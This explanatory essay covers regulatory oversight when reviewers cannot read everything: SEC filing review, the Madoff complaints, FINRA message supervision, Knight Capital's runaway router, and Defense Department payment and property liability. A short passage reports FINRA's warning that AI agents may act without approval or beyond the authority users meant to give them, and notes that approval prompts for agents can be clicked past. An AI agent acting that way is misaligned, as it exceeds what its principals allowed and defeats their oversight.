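Companies like to set the share price at the last moment, but Rule 430A, which lets them leave it out of the registration statement, applied only if the staff declared the statement effective. On 9 October the staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left the price out anyway, according to Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025). Law firms had asked for such a change.

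By 6 November companies had made roughly 140 filings that relied on the 20-day rule. LexBlog (2025) reports only 23 in the shutdown of 2018–19, apparently none of which took effect. This time several companies completed initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. ION Analytics identifies MapLight Therapeutics as the first to file for a listing this way. Dorsey (2025) cautioned that the SEC could still review the statements afterwards, ask for changes or issue a stop order. When the staff returned, they let the 20-day periods continue. According to Mondaq's *Back in Business*, companies did not have to restore the delaying paragraph.

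It was not a clean test of doing without review, because most of the 140 filings were amendments to earlier ones, which the staff may already have read. Navan, a travel-software company, had worked with its SEC reviewers to clear their outstanding comments just before the shutdown, according to its lawyers in Cooley's *How Navan's IPO Stayed the Course* (2025). Companies that expected awkward questions may also have waited for the staff, or may have hurried to avoid the questions. Without knowing which, nobody can fairly compare the companies that went ahead with those that waited.

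Navan shows how liability takes over when review stops. It went public at the end of October, and in February 2026 an investor sued the company, 11 individuals and more than a dozen underwriters. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the offering documents left out a 39% jump in sales and marketing costs, from $68.5 million in one quarter to about $95 million in the next. But the later quarter ended on 31 October, so an SEC reviewer could not have checked the full figure before the sale. EconoTimes' *Kahn Swick & Foti Opens Investigation Into Navan IPO Disclosures* (2026) reports that the prospectus had told buyers to expect such costs to rise.

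Navan denies liability, and the court has scheduled written arguments on dismissal through 18 December 2026. Investors had also sued Kyverna after its IPO in ordinary times, so one lawsuit is weak evidence of what the missing review would have caught.

### Six complaints about Madoff

Other parts of the SEC inspect investment firms and look into complaints about them. These complaints are fire alarms in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. The SEC received several about Bernard Madoff before he confessed in December 2008 to a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

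Kotz (2009), the SEC's inspector general, told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. The most detailed came from the financial analyst Harry Markopolos, who submitted versions in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including profits that were too steady and more options trading than the market could handle. A hedge fund manager raised similar doubts in 2003. In 2004 examiners found e-mails in which another firm's employees had worked out, step by step, that Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trades.

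People at the SEC read these complaints, and the agency carried out three examinations and two investigations. The trouble was what they chose to look for:

- In 1992 they investigated an associate of Madoff who had promised "100%" safe returns, made sure that the associate's customers got their money back, and did not ask whether Madoff had taken it from other clients.
- In 2004 and 2005 two teams in different offices concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of customers' orders. Neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it.
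- After the 2005 complaint, investigators spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with Madoff had told their own investors enough.

The basic check for a Ponzi scheme is to ask an independent party whether the trades took place. Examiners drafted a letter asking a stock-market body for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. One financial institution replied that it had no record of any trading in the account during the period, and nobody followed this up. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* illustrates the kind of discrepancy they would have found. One client account supposedly held $2.5 billion in shares when the central depository's records showed less than $18 million.

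The volume of complaints does little to excuse the SEC. In testimony that the SEC published, an official who passed complaints on to examiners said there were two or three a month, and that he or she sent them mainly to the regional office that covered the firm. Sorting by location did not help a complaint about options trading reach someone who understood options. Kotz found that the staff were inexperienced and often accepted Madoff's answers even when they were implausible.

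The examinations also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had looked at the business, and some were reassured. The SEC does not officially vouch for anyone, but people reasonably assume that an examiner who visits and finds nothing wrong has checked whether the money exists.

Kotz was preparing to recommend that examiners verify a sample of trades with outsiders whenever someone alleges fraud. He also planned to recommend that the SEC record why it did or did not pursue each complaint, and who decided. Sixteen years later, the same office was asking the disclosure reviewers to record their reasons too. The SEC now has a central system for tips, and since 2010 the law has let it pay informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. In fiscal 2024 it received 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

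## Brokerage firms: supervising messages and automated orders

The SEC leaves much of the daily oversight of stockbrokers to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for more than 3,000 member firms and can fine or expel them. A large firm's brokers may send millions of messages a year, and its computers can send thousands of orders to an exchange in a second. Neither FINRA nor the firms can read all of this, so FINRA's rules set out how a firm must supervise work it mostly does not read.

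### Messages that need approval first

FINRA sorts written messages mainly by how many people they reach. Its *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a "retail communication" as one that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A "registered principal", a manager qualified to supervise, "must approve each retail communication" before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA. Smaller mailings to retail customers count as correspondence, and this rule does not require a principal to approve them first, even if they recommend a share.

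Firms must file some kinds of retail communication with FINRA, whose staff review every filing. A principal should already have approved each one. Even so, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), 10% of the 172,898 communications that firms filed after first use between 2023 and 2025, or about 17,000, did not comply with the rules. In 2025 the staff took 15 business days on average to review such a filing, so a misleading advertisement could run for three weeks before FINRA alerted the firm.

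Approval may still be useful, because nobody counted the drafts that principals stopped or corrected. Some of the faults may have been minor, and the material that firms file is not a random sample of what they publish. Still, one in ten is a lot for material that a qualified supervisor is supposed to have read.

### Reviewing the rest by risk

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* lets each firm decide how much of its correspondence and internal messages to read. The firm must have written procedures that suit its size and business and that pick out items such as complaints and customers' instructions about their money. A firm that does not review all correspondence before it goes out must train its staff in the procedures, document the training and check that people follow them.

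Many firms use software that searches messages for words on a list. FINRA allows this, but each supervisor "is responsible for any deficiency in the system's criteria" that leaves the system badly designed, according to Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014). The criteria are hard to get right. A list containing "guarantee" will flag a harmless question about a loan guarantee and miss a broker who writes "you can't lose".

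A random sample can include that second message whatever words the broker used. FINRA's 2007 guidance lets firms sample any percentage of their messages that is reasonable for the firm, with no set minimum. A percentage is an odd target, since the number of messages sampled matters more. By the Rule of Three, if 500 messages sampled from a million are all clean, the million could still include up to 6,000 bad ones.

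Supervisors may delegate parts of the review, even to people not registered with FINRA, but a supervisor who does so "remains ultimately responsible for the performance of all necessary supervisory reviews". The firm must record who reviewed each message, when, and what it did about any significant problem. FINRA adds that "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". This is hard to enforce, because an e-mail that someone opened and marked as reviewed leaves the same record whether or not they read it.

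The firm cannot pass on its duty either. "Final responsibility for proper supervision shall rest with the member", meaning the firm. This duty is weaker than strict liability, because the rule requires a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. A firm that misses one dishonest e-mail has not necessarily broken the rule. But FINRA can punish a firm for a bad system before any customer has lost money.

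The rule is also meant to keep supervisors independent. They generally may not report to the people they supervise or depend on them for their pay. Supervisors may still be reluctant to offend a broker who brings in a tenth of a small firm's revenue, so the rule requires firms to guard against this as well.

### Messages that never reached a reviewer

In May 2013 FINRA fined LPL Financial $7.5 million after finding that the firm's system for storing and reviewing e-mail had failed at least 35 times since 2007. LPL, whose thousands of brokers mostly work as independent contractors, had grown fast without spending enough to keep the system up to date. Among other failures, it had not supervised 28 million e-mails that brokers sent and received under their own business names. LPL also had to set up a $1.5 million fund for customers whose legal claims against it might have suffered because e-mails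 were missing.

If the firm searched and sampled only the e-mails its system had captured, neither a word list nor a random sample would have found those 28 million. Counting each broker's archived e-mails would have helped more than reading them. A firm has reason to call a broker who has 200 customers but no e-mails in the archive for a month, just as the patent office had reason to look more closely at thousands of forms with one signature.

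Staff can also deliberately keep messages out of the archive. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff, including some supervisors, had discussed business on their personal phones.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A firm can correct a misleading e-mail the next day, but an order to an exchange may become a trade within a fraction of a second. In 2012, much went wrong at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, before anyone understood what was happening. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

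Knight's SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which from then on had no way to stop sending orders.

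The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight planned to replace Power Peg with code it wrote for the programme, and this code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight's technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one of them missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and no one checked it.

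Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, another Knight system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails about an error, "Power Peg disabled", before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, and the server kept sending orders for customers after their orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

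Senior staff noticed the unwanted shares piling up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that received the shares had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight also had no supervisory procedures for such an emergency. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which set off Power Peg on those too.

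By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Investors rescued the firm within a week, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss from the mistake. The prospect of a larger penalty would probably not have made Knight more careful, because the loss itself was enough to threaten the firm's survival.

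Knight overlooked a warning about its own systems, and a Robinhood company later did something similar. In a 2025 case against Robinhood, FINRA found that the company had not responded reasonably to several signs of delays in its system for clearing trades.

### Limits that software enforces

Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the market access rule it adopted in November 2010. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block an order before it leaves if it is erroneous or would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset limit. With a narrow exception, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker can't simply rely on a customer's assurance that the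 customer's software is safe.

The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. Knight's 2012 certification did not state that its controls complied. According to the SEC, Knight's reviews had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Such reviews could not find missing controls, and nobody had asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

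A limit on the total can catch a fault that a person reading orders one by one would miss. Knight's unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each, and an order of that size would not have looked strange to a reader. At the average pace, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after roughly 40 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $7 million.

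The limit has to be the right one, though. Knight capped the price of its orders at 9.5% above or below the best price in the market, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. Even if it had applied, it would not have limited the number of shares.

The limit also has to block the order, not just display a warning. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Software blocked $255 billion of it. The rest triggered a pop-up listing 711 warnings, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling past the first 18 lines, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Approval prompts for AI agents can fail in the same way.

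Even a well-chosen limit won't catch a small order that is wrong for the customer. If a broker talks a retired teacher into putting $20,000 into an overly risky fund, the order is far below any limit that would have saved Knight. The firm will find the problem only if someone reads the messages between the broker and the teacher, or if the teacher complains.

### What FINRA has told firms about AI agents

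Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes AI agents as a new focus in FINRA's annual report to firms, published in December 2025. The report's chapter *GenAI* warns that agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them, and that their multi-step work can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to involve a person, how to track what the agent does and how to restrict it. For generative AI in general, it also mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

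FINRA followed this in January 2026 with observations from its talks with firms, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists six types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, including agents that look for fraud and agents that choose and carry out trades. Ruppert points out that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes.

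None of this creates new requirements, and FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. But some of those rules fit agents poorly. Rule 3110 requires firms to assign every registered person to a supervisor. It also sets a presumption against one on-site supervisor running two of a firm's supervisory offices, and a firm that wants an exception must consider whether that person has the time. An AI agent is not a registered person, and in its statements on agents, FINRA does not indicate how many one supervisor could reasonably answer for or what share of their work someone should read.

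In July 2026 FINRA proposed to stop requiring a principal's approval for every retail communication. One reason was that AI can produce them quickly and in large volumes. Another was that the right level of supervision depends on a message's recipients and content, and is hard to settle for AI-generated material. If an AI tool words the same recommendation differently for each of 10,000 customers, it isn't obvious whether the firm has sent one retail communication or 10,000 pieces of correspondence.

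Under the proposal, each firm would decide which material needs approval before it is sent, considering factors such as how complex the product is, who prepared the message and whether it recommends an investment. The firm would remain fully responsible for everything it sends, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It would also have to train staff and check whether its procedures worked. The firm could include a random sample of unapproved messages in that check, but the proposal does not require it to.

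One of FINRA's arguments for relaxing a related rule is weak. Firms now have to file advertisements before use if they make certain comparisons of investment funds' performance, and FINRA would let firms file them afterwards. It reasons that only 13% of these filings broke the rules, compared with 24% of everything that firms filed before use. But about four-fifths of the failures behind the 24% came from new firms, whose filings failed 69% of the time. The 13% rate is also slightly higher than the 10% failure rate for material that firms file after first use.

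FINRA took comments until 11 September. In *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins supported a risk-based approach because brokers and outsiders can now produce a lot of content relative to the number of compliance staff, but also asked for guidance on how firms should document their choices. The inspector general's criticism of the SEC suggests that this question is worth settling in advance.

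In May 2026 Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could let their own AI agents trade for them, with spending controls and a way to disable an agent instantly. According to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), the agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer has put there. Knight lacked this kind of limit, which a customer can understand without knowing how the agent works.

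Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that Robinhood's disclosures put all the risk of an agent's trades on the customer. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC about brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers. It is reasonable for customers to bear some of the risk, since they can choose how much money to expose. But if the same fault leads 10,000 agents to make a bad trade, the broker can see all of those trades, while each customer sees only their own. The broker has less reason to look for them if customers bear the whole loss.

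## Military logistics: personal liability for payments and equipment

When an AI agent makes a bad trade for a brokerage customer, the customer or the firm bears the loss. In the US Department of Defense, an official who approves a wrong payment can owe the money personally, and soldiers can owe money for equipment they signed for and lost. The department can't expect these people to look at everything. In 2003, one payment office in Columbus, Ohio, handled about 78,000 payment requests a month, worth $7.2 billion.

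### The people behind a payment

DoD's *Certifying Officers, Departmental Accountable Officials, and Review Officials* (2022), a chapter of its financial regulation, acknowledges that it is difficult for any single official to personally control every part of a transaction. The department therefore relies on automated systems and a chain of named people.

Suppose an air base orders 40 office chairs for $8,000. A clerk at the loading dock records that 40 chairs have arrived. If the department has appointed the clerk as a "departmental accountable official", the clerk is formally responsible for giving correct information to whoever approves the payment. A certifying officer then checks the supplier's invoice against the contract and the clerk's record, and certifies that the voucher (the document that authorises the payment) is legal and correct. A disbursing officer sends the money.

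If only 30 chairs arrived, the government has lost $2,000. The clerk is liable only if negligent, for example by signing for sealed boxes without counting the chairs inside. The certifying officer owes the $2,000 automatically, unless the department recovers it from the supplier or the officer wins relief from the debt. The disbursing officer can usually get relief too, because they paid the amount on the voucher. They would not have that excuse if they had paid $80,000 on a voucher for $8,000.

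Nobody may both supply the data and certify the payment for the same type of voucher, and disbursing officers can't appoint the certifying officers whose vouchers they will pay. The department relaxes such rules on ships and in emergencies, where there may be too few people to separate the jobs. Commanders who combine jobs for small purchases have to accept a higher risk of error and theft, and should try to reduce it by rotating duties or reviewing payments afterwards.

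### Liable until cleared

GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) describes the certifying officer's liability as "strict". The liability arises as soon as an improper payment goes out, before anyone determines fault, but it is not strict in the usual sense because an officer who was careful can be cleared.

Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may clear an officer who relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth by reasonable inquiry. This might apply if someone had skilfully forged a delivery record. The Comptroller General may also clear an officer if the government took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government got value for its money. This could cover a repair that the base needed and received but the contract didn't include.

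The department's regulation uses the more accurate term "presumption of negligence". An officer must disprove negligence and also show that their conduct was not the immediate cause of the loss.

The law allows the Comptroller General to clear an officer on these grounds but does not require it. The Comptroller General can refuse if the head of the agency did not try hard enough to recover the money, so a careful officer could end up paying because a superior was slow to seek repayment from a supplier.

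Certifying officers are still in a much better position than the Australians who had to disprove their Robodebts. They have the invoice and the contract, they can refuse to sign, and they can ask for a decision in advance if they doubt that a payment is legal.

The size of the payments is a more serious problem. The average voucher at the Columbus office was worth about $92,000, probably more than most certifying officers earned in a year, so few of them could have repaid one that was completely wrong.

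### What one signature covers

A certifying officer's authority comes from a written form that names the types of payment the officer may certify, such as travel or purchase cards. The department tells people filling it in to avoid the word "various". Handwritten corrections aren't allowed, so any change requires a new form. Officers must complete a training course before they start and a refresher every year. They may not delegate their authority, even to a trusted assistant while they are on leave.

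In "batch certification", one officer can sign for a file of thousands of payments. The officer attests that the file contains a stated number of payments adding up to a stated total, and that each voucher in it has a certification. If the file holds 5,000 payments and other officers have already certified 4,990 of them, those officers remain liable for the vouchers they certified, and the officer who signs for the file becomes liable for the remaining ten. The signer therefore has a good reason to search for uncertified vouchers, which a computer can do in seconds, but no reason to reread the rest. An officer who later changes a certified voucher, for instance by adding interest for late payment, is liable only for the change.

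Officers may also rely on data from automated systems that the department has certified under a 1996 law on federal financial systems. The department accepts a fully automated system that checks every record before payment in place of examining invoices by hand. But GAO said in 2003 that automation does not change the officer's liability, and that officers need reason to believe that the main controls work. Few certifying officers could judge this from the software itself, so in practice they have to rely on tests done by others.

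The officials who review payments are not liable for them. If they doubt a payment, they send the certifying officer an inquiry, which the two sides must resolve within 30 days. A reviewer loses no money for missing an error, but also has less reason to hide one found late.

### When the law excuses not reading

Since 1964 Congress has let agencies examine only a sample of their vouchers before payment if this saves money. Under the U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies*, a certifying or disbursing officer who acts in good faith is not liable for a bad voucher that went unexamined because of the sampling procedure. The officer and the head of the agency must still try diligently to recover the money, and whoever received it owes it back.

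The excuse protects only officers who followed a sampling plan. It does not cover an officer who leaves a voucher unread for convenience, or one who picks out a few vouchers that look typical. Under the department's 2022 text, the plan must define the population, the sample size, how staff select the vouchers and how they will analyse the results. A qualified statistician must write or review the plan, and the agency must update it as error rates change.

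The 2022 text also limits sampling to vouchers of $2,500 or less, and each agency has to set its own limit within that cap by comparing costs and benefits. Larger payments need an examination before the money goes out. The *Department of Defense Financial Management Regulation* now lists an October 2024 edition of this chapter as current, so an officer signing today would have to follow that edition.

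Suppose an office pays 20,000 small vouchers a month and examining each one costs $15. Two per cent of the vouchers are wrong, and each error costs the government $200 on average.

- Examining all of them costs 20,000 × $15 = $300,000.
- Examining a random sample of 500 costs 500 × $15 = $7,500.
- Of the 19,500 vouchers outside the sample, 2%, or 390, are wrong, and the government loses 390 × $200 = $78,000.

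Sampling costs $85,500 altogether, so it saves $214,500 a month even if the office recovers nothing. Under the legal protection, the public bears whatever part of the $78,000 loss the office can't recover. Otherwise the certifying officers would owe that money, and they would sensibly refuse to sign until someone had examined every voucher. The officers remain responsible for the 500 vouchers in the sample. About ten of these will be wrong, and an officer who misses two of them owes about $400. An organisation could offer a similar bargain to the people who supervise its AI agents.

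GAO's manual compares the same costs and asks agencies to work out a "tolerable error rate", the highest rate at which sampling still saves money. Let *r* be the share of vouchers that are wrong, *L* the average loss on each of those, and *c* the cost of examining a voucher. If examiners catch every error they see, leaving a voucher unread pays as long as the expected loss is smaller than the cost of reading it:

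*rL* < *c*, or *r* < *c*/*L*

In the example the limit is 15/200, or 7.5%. If 60 of the 500 sampled vouchers were wrong, or 12%, the office should go back to reading all of them. But for contract payments where a mistake costs $20,000 on average, the limit would be 15/20,000, or about one voucher in 1,300. A sample of 500 could not show that errors were that rare, which is a good argument for a low ceiling. By the Rule of Three, even a sample with no errors would be compatible with a rate of 0.6%, eight times the limit.

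The calculation leaves out how suppliers might react. A supplier who knows that the office rarely reads small vouchers could split a $4,800 bill into two $2,400 bills.

### The request to sample up to $500,000

The Columbus office belonged to the Defense Finance and Accounting Service (DFAS), which pays the department's bills. Each month, software automatically approved and paid about 35,000 of the office's 78,000 vouchers. Roughly 120 examiners and supervisors prepared the other 43,000 by hand, for reasons such as a modified contract or a failed automated check.

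About 55,000 of the vouchers were for more than $2,500, so the rules required each of these to be examined before payment. An independent review team equivalent to 6.5 full-time employees examined about 1,500 of them a month, or less than 3%. At that pace, examining them all would have taken about 240 people.

DFAS asked GAO to approve a different plan. The team would examine every manually prepared voucher of $500,000 or more, plus a statistical sample drawn from the smaller manual vouchers and from automatic vouchers of any size. DFAS expected the team to cover more than 53% of the dollars instead of 6.5%, and projected savings of about $4.2 million a year.

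GAO refused in August 2003. It did not object to sampling in principle, but it did not believe DFAS's savings estimate. DFAS had based the estimate on earlier reviews of between 985 and 1,894 vouchers a month, and it could not show how the review team had set those numbers or picked the vouchers. The team had also recorded only the first error on each voucher. It found errors in 2,019 of 15,021 vouchers (13.4%), but nobody knew the total number of errors.

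GAO also suspected that DFAS had based the ceiling on how many vouchers 6.5 people could read, when it should have started from the error rate the government could tolerate. GAO was also worried about the payment system, which dated from 1968. Almost $1 in every $4 of recent transactions, or $49 billion out of $198 billion, was an adjustment to an earlier payment. The department had cancelled the intended replacement in December 2002 after seven years of work.

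DFAS's figures suggest that it should have been examining many more vouchers. The errors the team found included about $4.8 million in overpayments, or $320 for each voucher it examined. If each team member cost $100,000 a year, which is a guess, examining a voucher cost about $36. Leaving a voucher unread makes sense only if the expected loss is less than that. The average overpayment may have been lower among the unexamined vouchers, because the team chose which ones to examine and could have picked suspicious ones, but even a tenth of $320 would nearly have covered the cost.

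However, the refusal didn't give DFAS another 230 examiners. GAO compared the plan with a rule that the office wasn't following. Under the plan, the same few people would have reviewed payments worth about eight times as much as those the team actually reviewed, and they might well have caught more mistakes.

GAO's argument about liability was stronger. It warned that officers who relied on the plan without GAO's approval risked having to repay improper payments themselves. With approval, the public would have borne those losses, and nobody had a sound estimate of their size. DFAS could still have had the team read the largest vouchers, drawn a proper random sample of the rest, and returned to GAO with better numbers.

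Under the 2022 text, such requests go to the department's own comptroller. The comptroller knows the payment systems better than an outsider would, but also has more reason to welcome a plan that saves the department money.

### Purchase cards and a box of coffee cups

Many government employees buy supplies with purchase cards, which work like company credit cards. Each cardholder checks the monthly statement, and an approving official reviews it and often certifies the bill for payment.

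The department's guidance normally limits an approving official to seven card accounts. In 2001, GAO auditors found one official at a Navy research centre in San Diego responsible for approving the bills of more than 1,000 cardholders. If each cardholder made ten purchases a month and the official spent two minutes on each purchase, the reviews would take about 330 hours a month, roughly the hours of two full-time employees. With seven cardholders, they would take a little over two hours. Navy instructions at the time also came close to letting officials approve bills unread, because officials could presume that charges were proper unless a cardholder told them otherwise in writing.

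A limit on accounts only roughly limits work, because one busy cardholder can make more purchases than six others combined. Even people who have time to read may not do so. GAO estimated from a random sample that about 41% of card purchases across the federal government in 2005 and 2006 lacked either proper authorisation or evidence that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods.

GAO's *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore* (decision B-307693, 2007) shows what happens to an official who approves payments too readily. Elmore certified card payments for an office of the Defense Logistics Agency in Ohio. Internal auditors objected to four payments: $360 in total for two restaurant lunches for 23 employees and contractors, $22.81 for disposable coffee cups for visitors, and a $20 late fee to a university. They held Elmore liable for all $402.81, and the office asked GAO to relieve him of liability.

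The office's request had some basis in the agency's instructions, which told officials like Elmore not to dispute questionable charges if the bank was entitled to its money. Under the card contract, the government owed the bank even for unauthorised purchases, so the instructions, read literally, left the certifying officer nothing to do except look out for fraud. GAO rejected that reading because the law makes certifying officers responsible for whether a payment is legal, and they can't carry out that duty unless they can question charges.

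GAO then asked whether Elmore had acted in good faith, meaning that Elmore neither doubted the payments nor had good reason to. Local rules banned buying food with the cards. A 2002 audit had already found Elmore liable for coffee cups, though Elmore was let off. Elmore claimed to have oral approval for both the lunches and the cups, but the people who had supposedly given it denied doing so.

The late fee is closest to the problem of unread cases. A retiring cardholder left her successor a note saying that a late fee might appear. When it did, the successor relied on the note, signed the statement and passed it to Elmore, who certified it. There is no sign that anyone asked what the fee was for. The university later found that it should never have charged the fee, but refused to refund it because too much time had passed. GAO thought that a late fee with no supporting documents should have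 prompted Elmore to ask about it, and denied relief for all four payments.

The auditors and lawyers surely cost the government far more than $402.81. But Elmore could afford to pay that amount, which makes the threat to collect it believable, unlike a threat to collect $92,000. An attentive reader could also have noticed the charges in a minute. The case would have been much harder to defend if Elmore had been responsible for 1,000 cardholders.

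GAO could decide the matter only because the Defense Logistics Agency is not one of the armed forces. When a certifying officer in the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps seeks relief on grounds of good faith, the department makes the findings and GAO must accept them.

### Five kinds of responsibility for a radio

Unlike a payment, which happens once, a radio may pass through dozens of hands in ten years. The Army's *Property Accountability* (2023), a 230-page regulation, combines procedures for issuing, tracking and returning equipment that were previously spread across several documents. The Army distinguishes five kinds of responsibility, and several people can be responsible for the same radio at once.

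| Responsibility | Who might have it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The captain in charge of the company | The post itself; the captain can't delegate it |
| Supervisory | The sergeant whose soldiers use the radio | Supervising them, with or without a signature |
| Direct | The lieutenant who signed for the radio | The signature, or a written appointment |
| Custodial | The supply sergeant who keeps it in a storeroom | Having charge of stored property |
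| Personal | The soldier carrying it | Having it in hand, with or without a signature |

The military's rules on personal liability handle shared responsibility better than most offices do. A captain can still be liable when a lieutenant signed for the equipment, and so can a soldier who leaves a radio on a bus without ever having been asked to sign for it. The captain is responsible for making sure the company has a working system for looking after its equipment, while the soldier is responsible only for looking after the radio.

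The Army tracks direct responsibility with hand receipts, which are signed lists of items and, for important equipment, serial numbers. The captain typically signs for everything the company has. Lieutenants then sign for what their platoons use, sergeants for their share of that, and soldiers for what they carry. If a radio goes missing, an investigator can follow the signatures down to the last person who accepted it.

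### Counting equipment and paying for losses

Someone who signs a hand receipt is supposed to have seen the items, unlike a certifying officer who signs for a file of 5,000 payments. When a new captain takes over a company, the old and new captains count everything together. The new captain has every reason to be thorough, because they would have to pay for anything found missing later. That makes the count one of the few checks an office can get with almost no extra effort.

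Between such handovers, units hold rotating inventories. A company might count about a tenth of its property each month, which covers everything within a year. Units must count weapons by serial number every month, and the same person may not do the count two months in a row.

A rotating inventory eventually reaches every item, unlike a random sample, but people can predict when. A platoon that has lost two generators and knows the count is in March can borrow two from its neighbours for the week. Serial numbers make this harder, and a few surprise counts of randomly chosen items would too.

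When something is missing and nobody offers to pay, the Army can appoint an investigator. The investigator has to establish that there was a loss, that someone had one of the five kinds of responsibility for the item, and that this person's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the loss. The person can see the evidence and reply before a senior officer decides, and can appeal afterwards.

When equipment is lost, the Army generally has to show fault, whereas a certifying officer has to disprove it. The difference is reasonable because soldiers use radios in rivers and under fire, so a missing radio is weaker evidence of carelessness than an illegal payment made at a desk. The Army also normally limits what a person owes to one month's basic pay, with exceptions such as a soldier's personal weapon. A lieutenant on $4,000 a month who negligently loses a $30,000 generator would usually owe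 $4,000, and the public would bear the other $26,000. The limit keeps the debt collectable, but it also means the Army can't count on the lieutenant to take as much care as the generator's value warrants.

### Missing weapons, missing parts and extra trucks

Signed receipts establish responsibility only if someone collects them. In July 2007 GAO reported that the US command training Iraq's security forces could not fully account for about 110,000 rifles and 80,000 pistols. The command's former head had reported issuing 185,000 AK-47 rifles and 170,000 pistols by September 2005, but the command's property books recorded only about 75,000 of the rifles and 90,000 of the pistols. The command had no central property book until December 2005 and had not consistently collected documents showing which Iraqi units received which weapons. Many of the weapons may have reached the right people, but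 without receipts nobody could confirm this or hold anyone down the chain responsible.

Contractors hold a worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter, and they and the Defense Department had not agreed on whether these counted as government property in the contractors' care. In 2023 GAO reported that contractors had lost more than a million parts since 2018, worth over $85 million, and that the programme's office had reviewed less than 2% of the losses. The parts were worth about $85 each on average, so most of the losses were presumably small. Even so, when so few losses are reviewed, contractors have little reason to worry about losing more parts.

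The Army's books listed more trucks than it owned, according to Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026). When staff typed in serial numbers during maintenance, they sometimes entered the letter O instead of a zero, and the maintenance system registered a new vehicle. The Army found the duplicates when it pulled data from many systems into one. It also found buildings recorded with extra zeros in their floor area, and supplies still listed after units had used them up.

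A captain counting trucks in a motor pool would have found the right number and had no reason to suspect the maintenance records. The mistake was easy to see only by comparing the records with each other.

### Nine failed audits

Auditors have examined the whole department's accounts every year since 2018, and the department has never passed. For fiscal year 2025, its inspector general issued a "disclaimer of opinion", meaning the department could not provide enough reliable evidence for auditors to judge its accounts (DoW OIG, 2026). Military Times' *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* (2025) reports that auditors found 26 material weaknesses, and that the shortcomings included omissions in the F-35 programme.

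The department failed its ninth straight audit in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), 14 of its 25 separately audited parts passed, up from 11 the year before, and those 14 hold 56% of its assets. The 56% is a little high for now, because the department's announcement, in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), includes opinions it does not expect until January and February 2027. Congress has given the department until fiscal year 2028 to pass as a whole.

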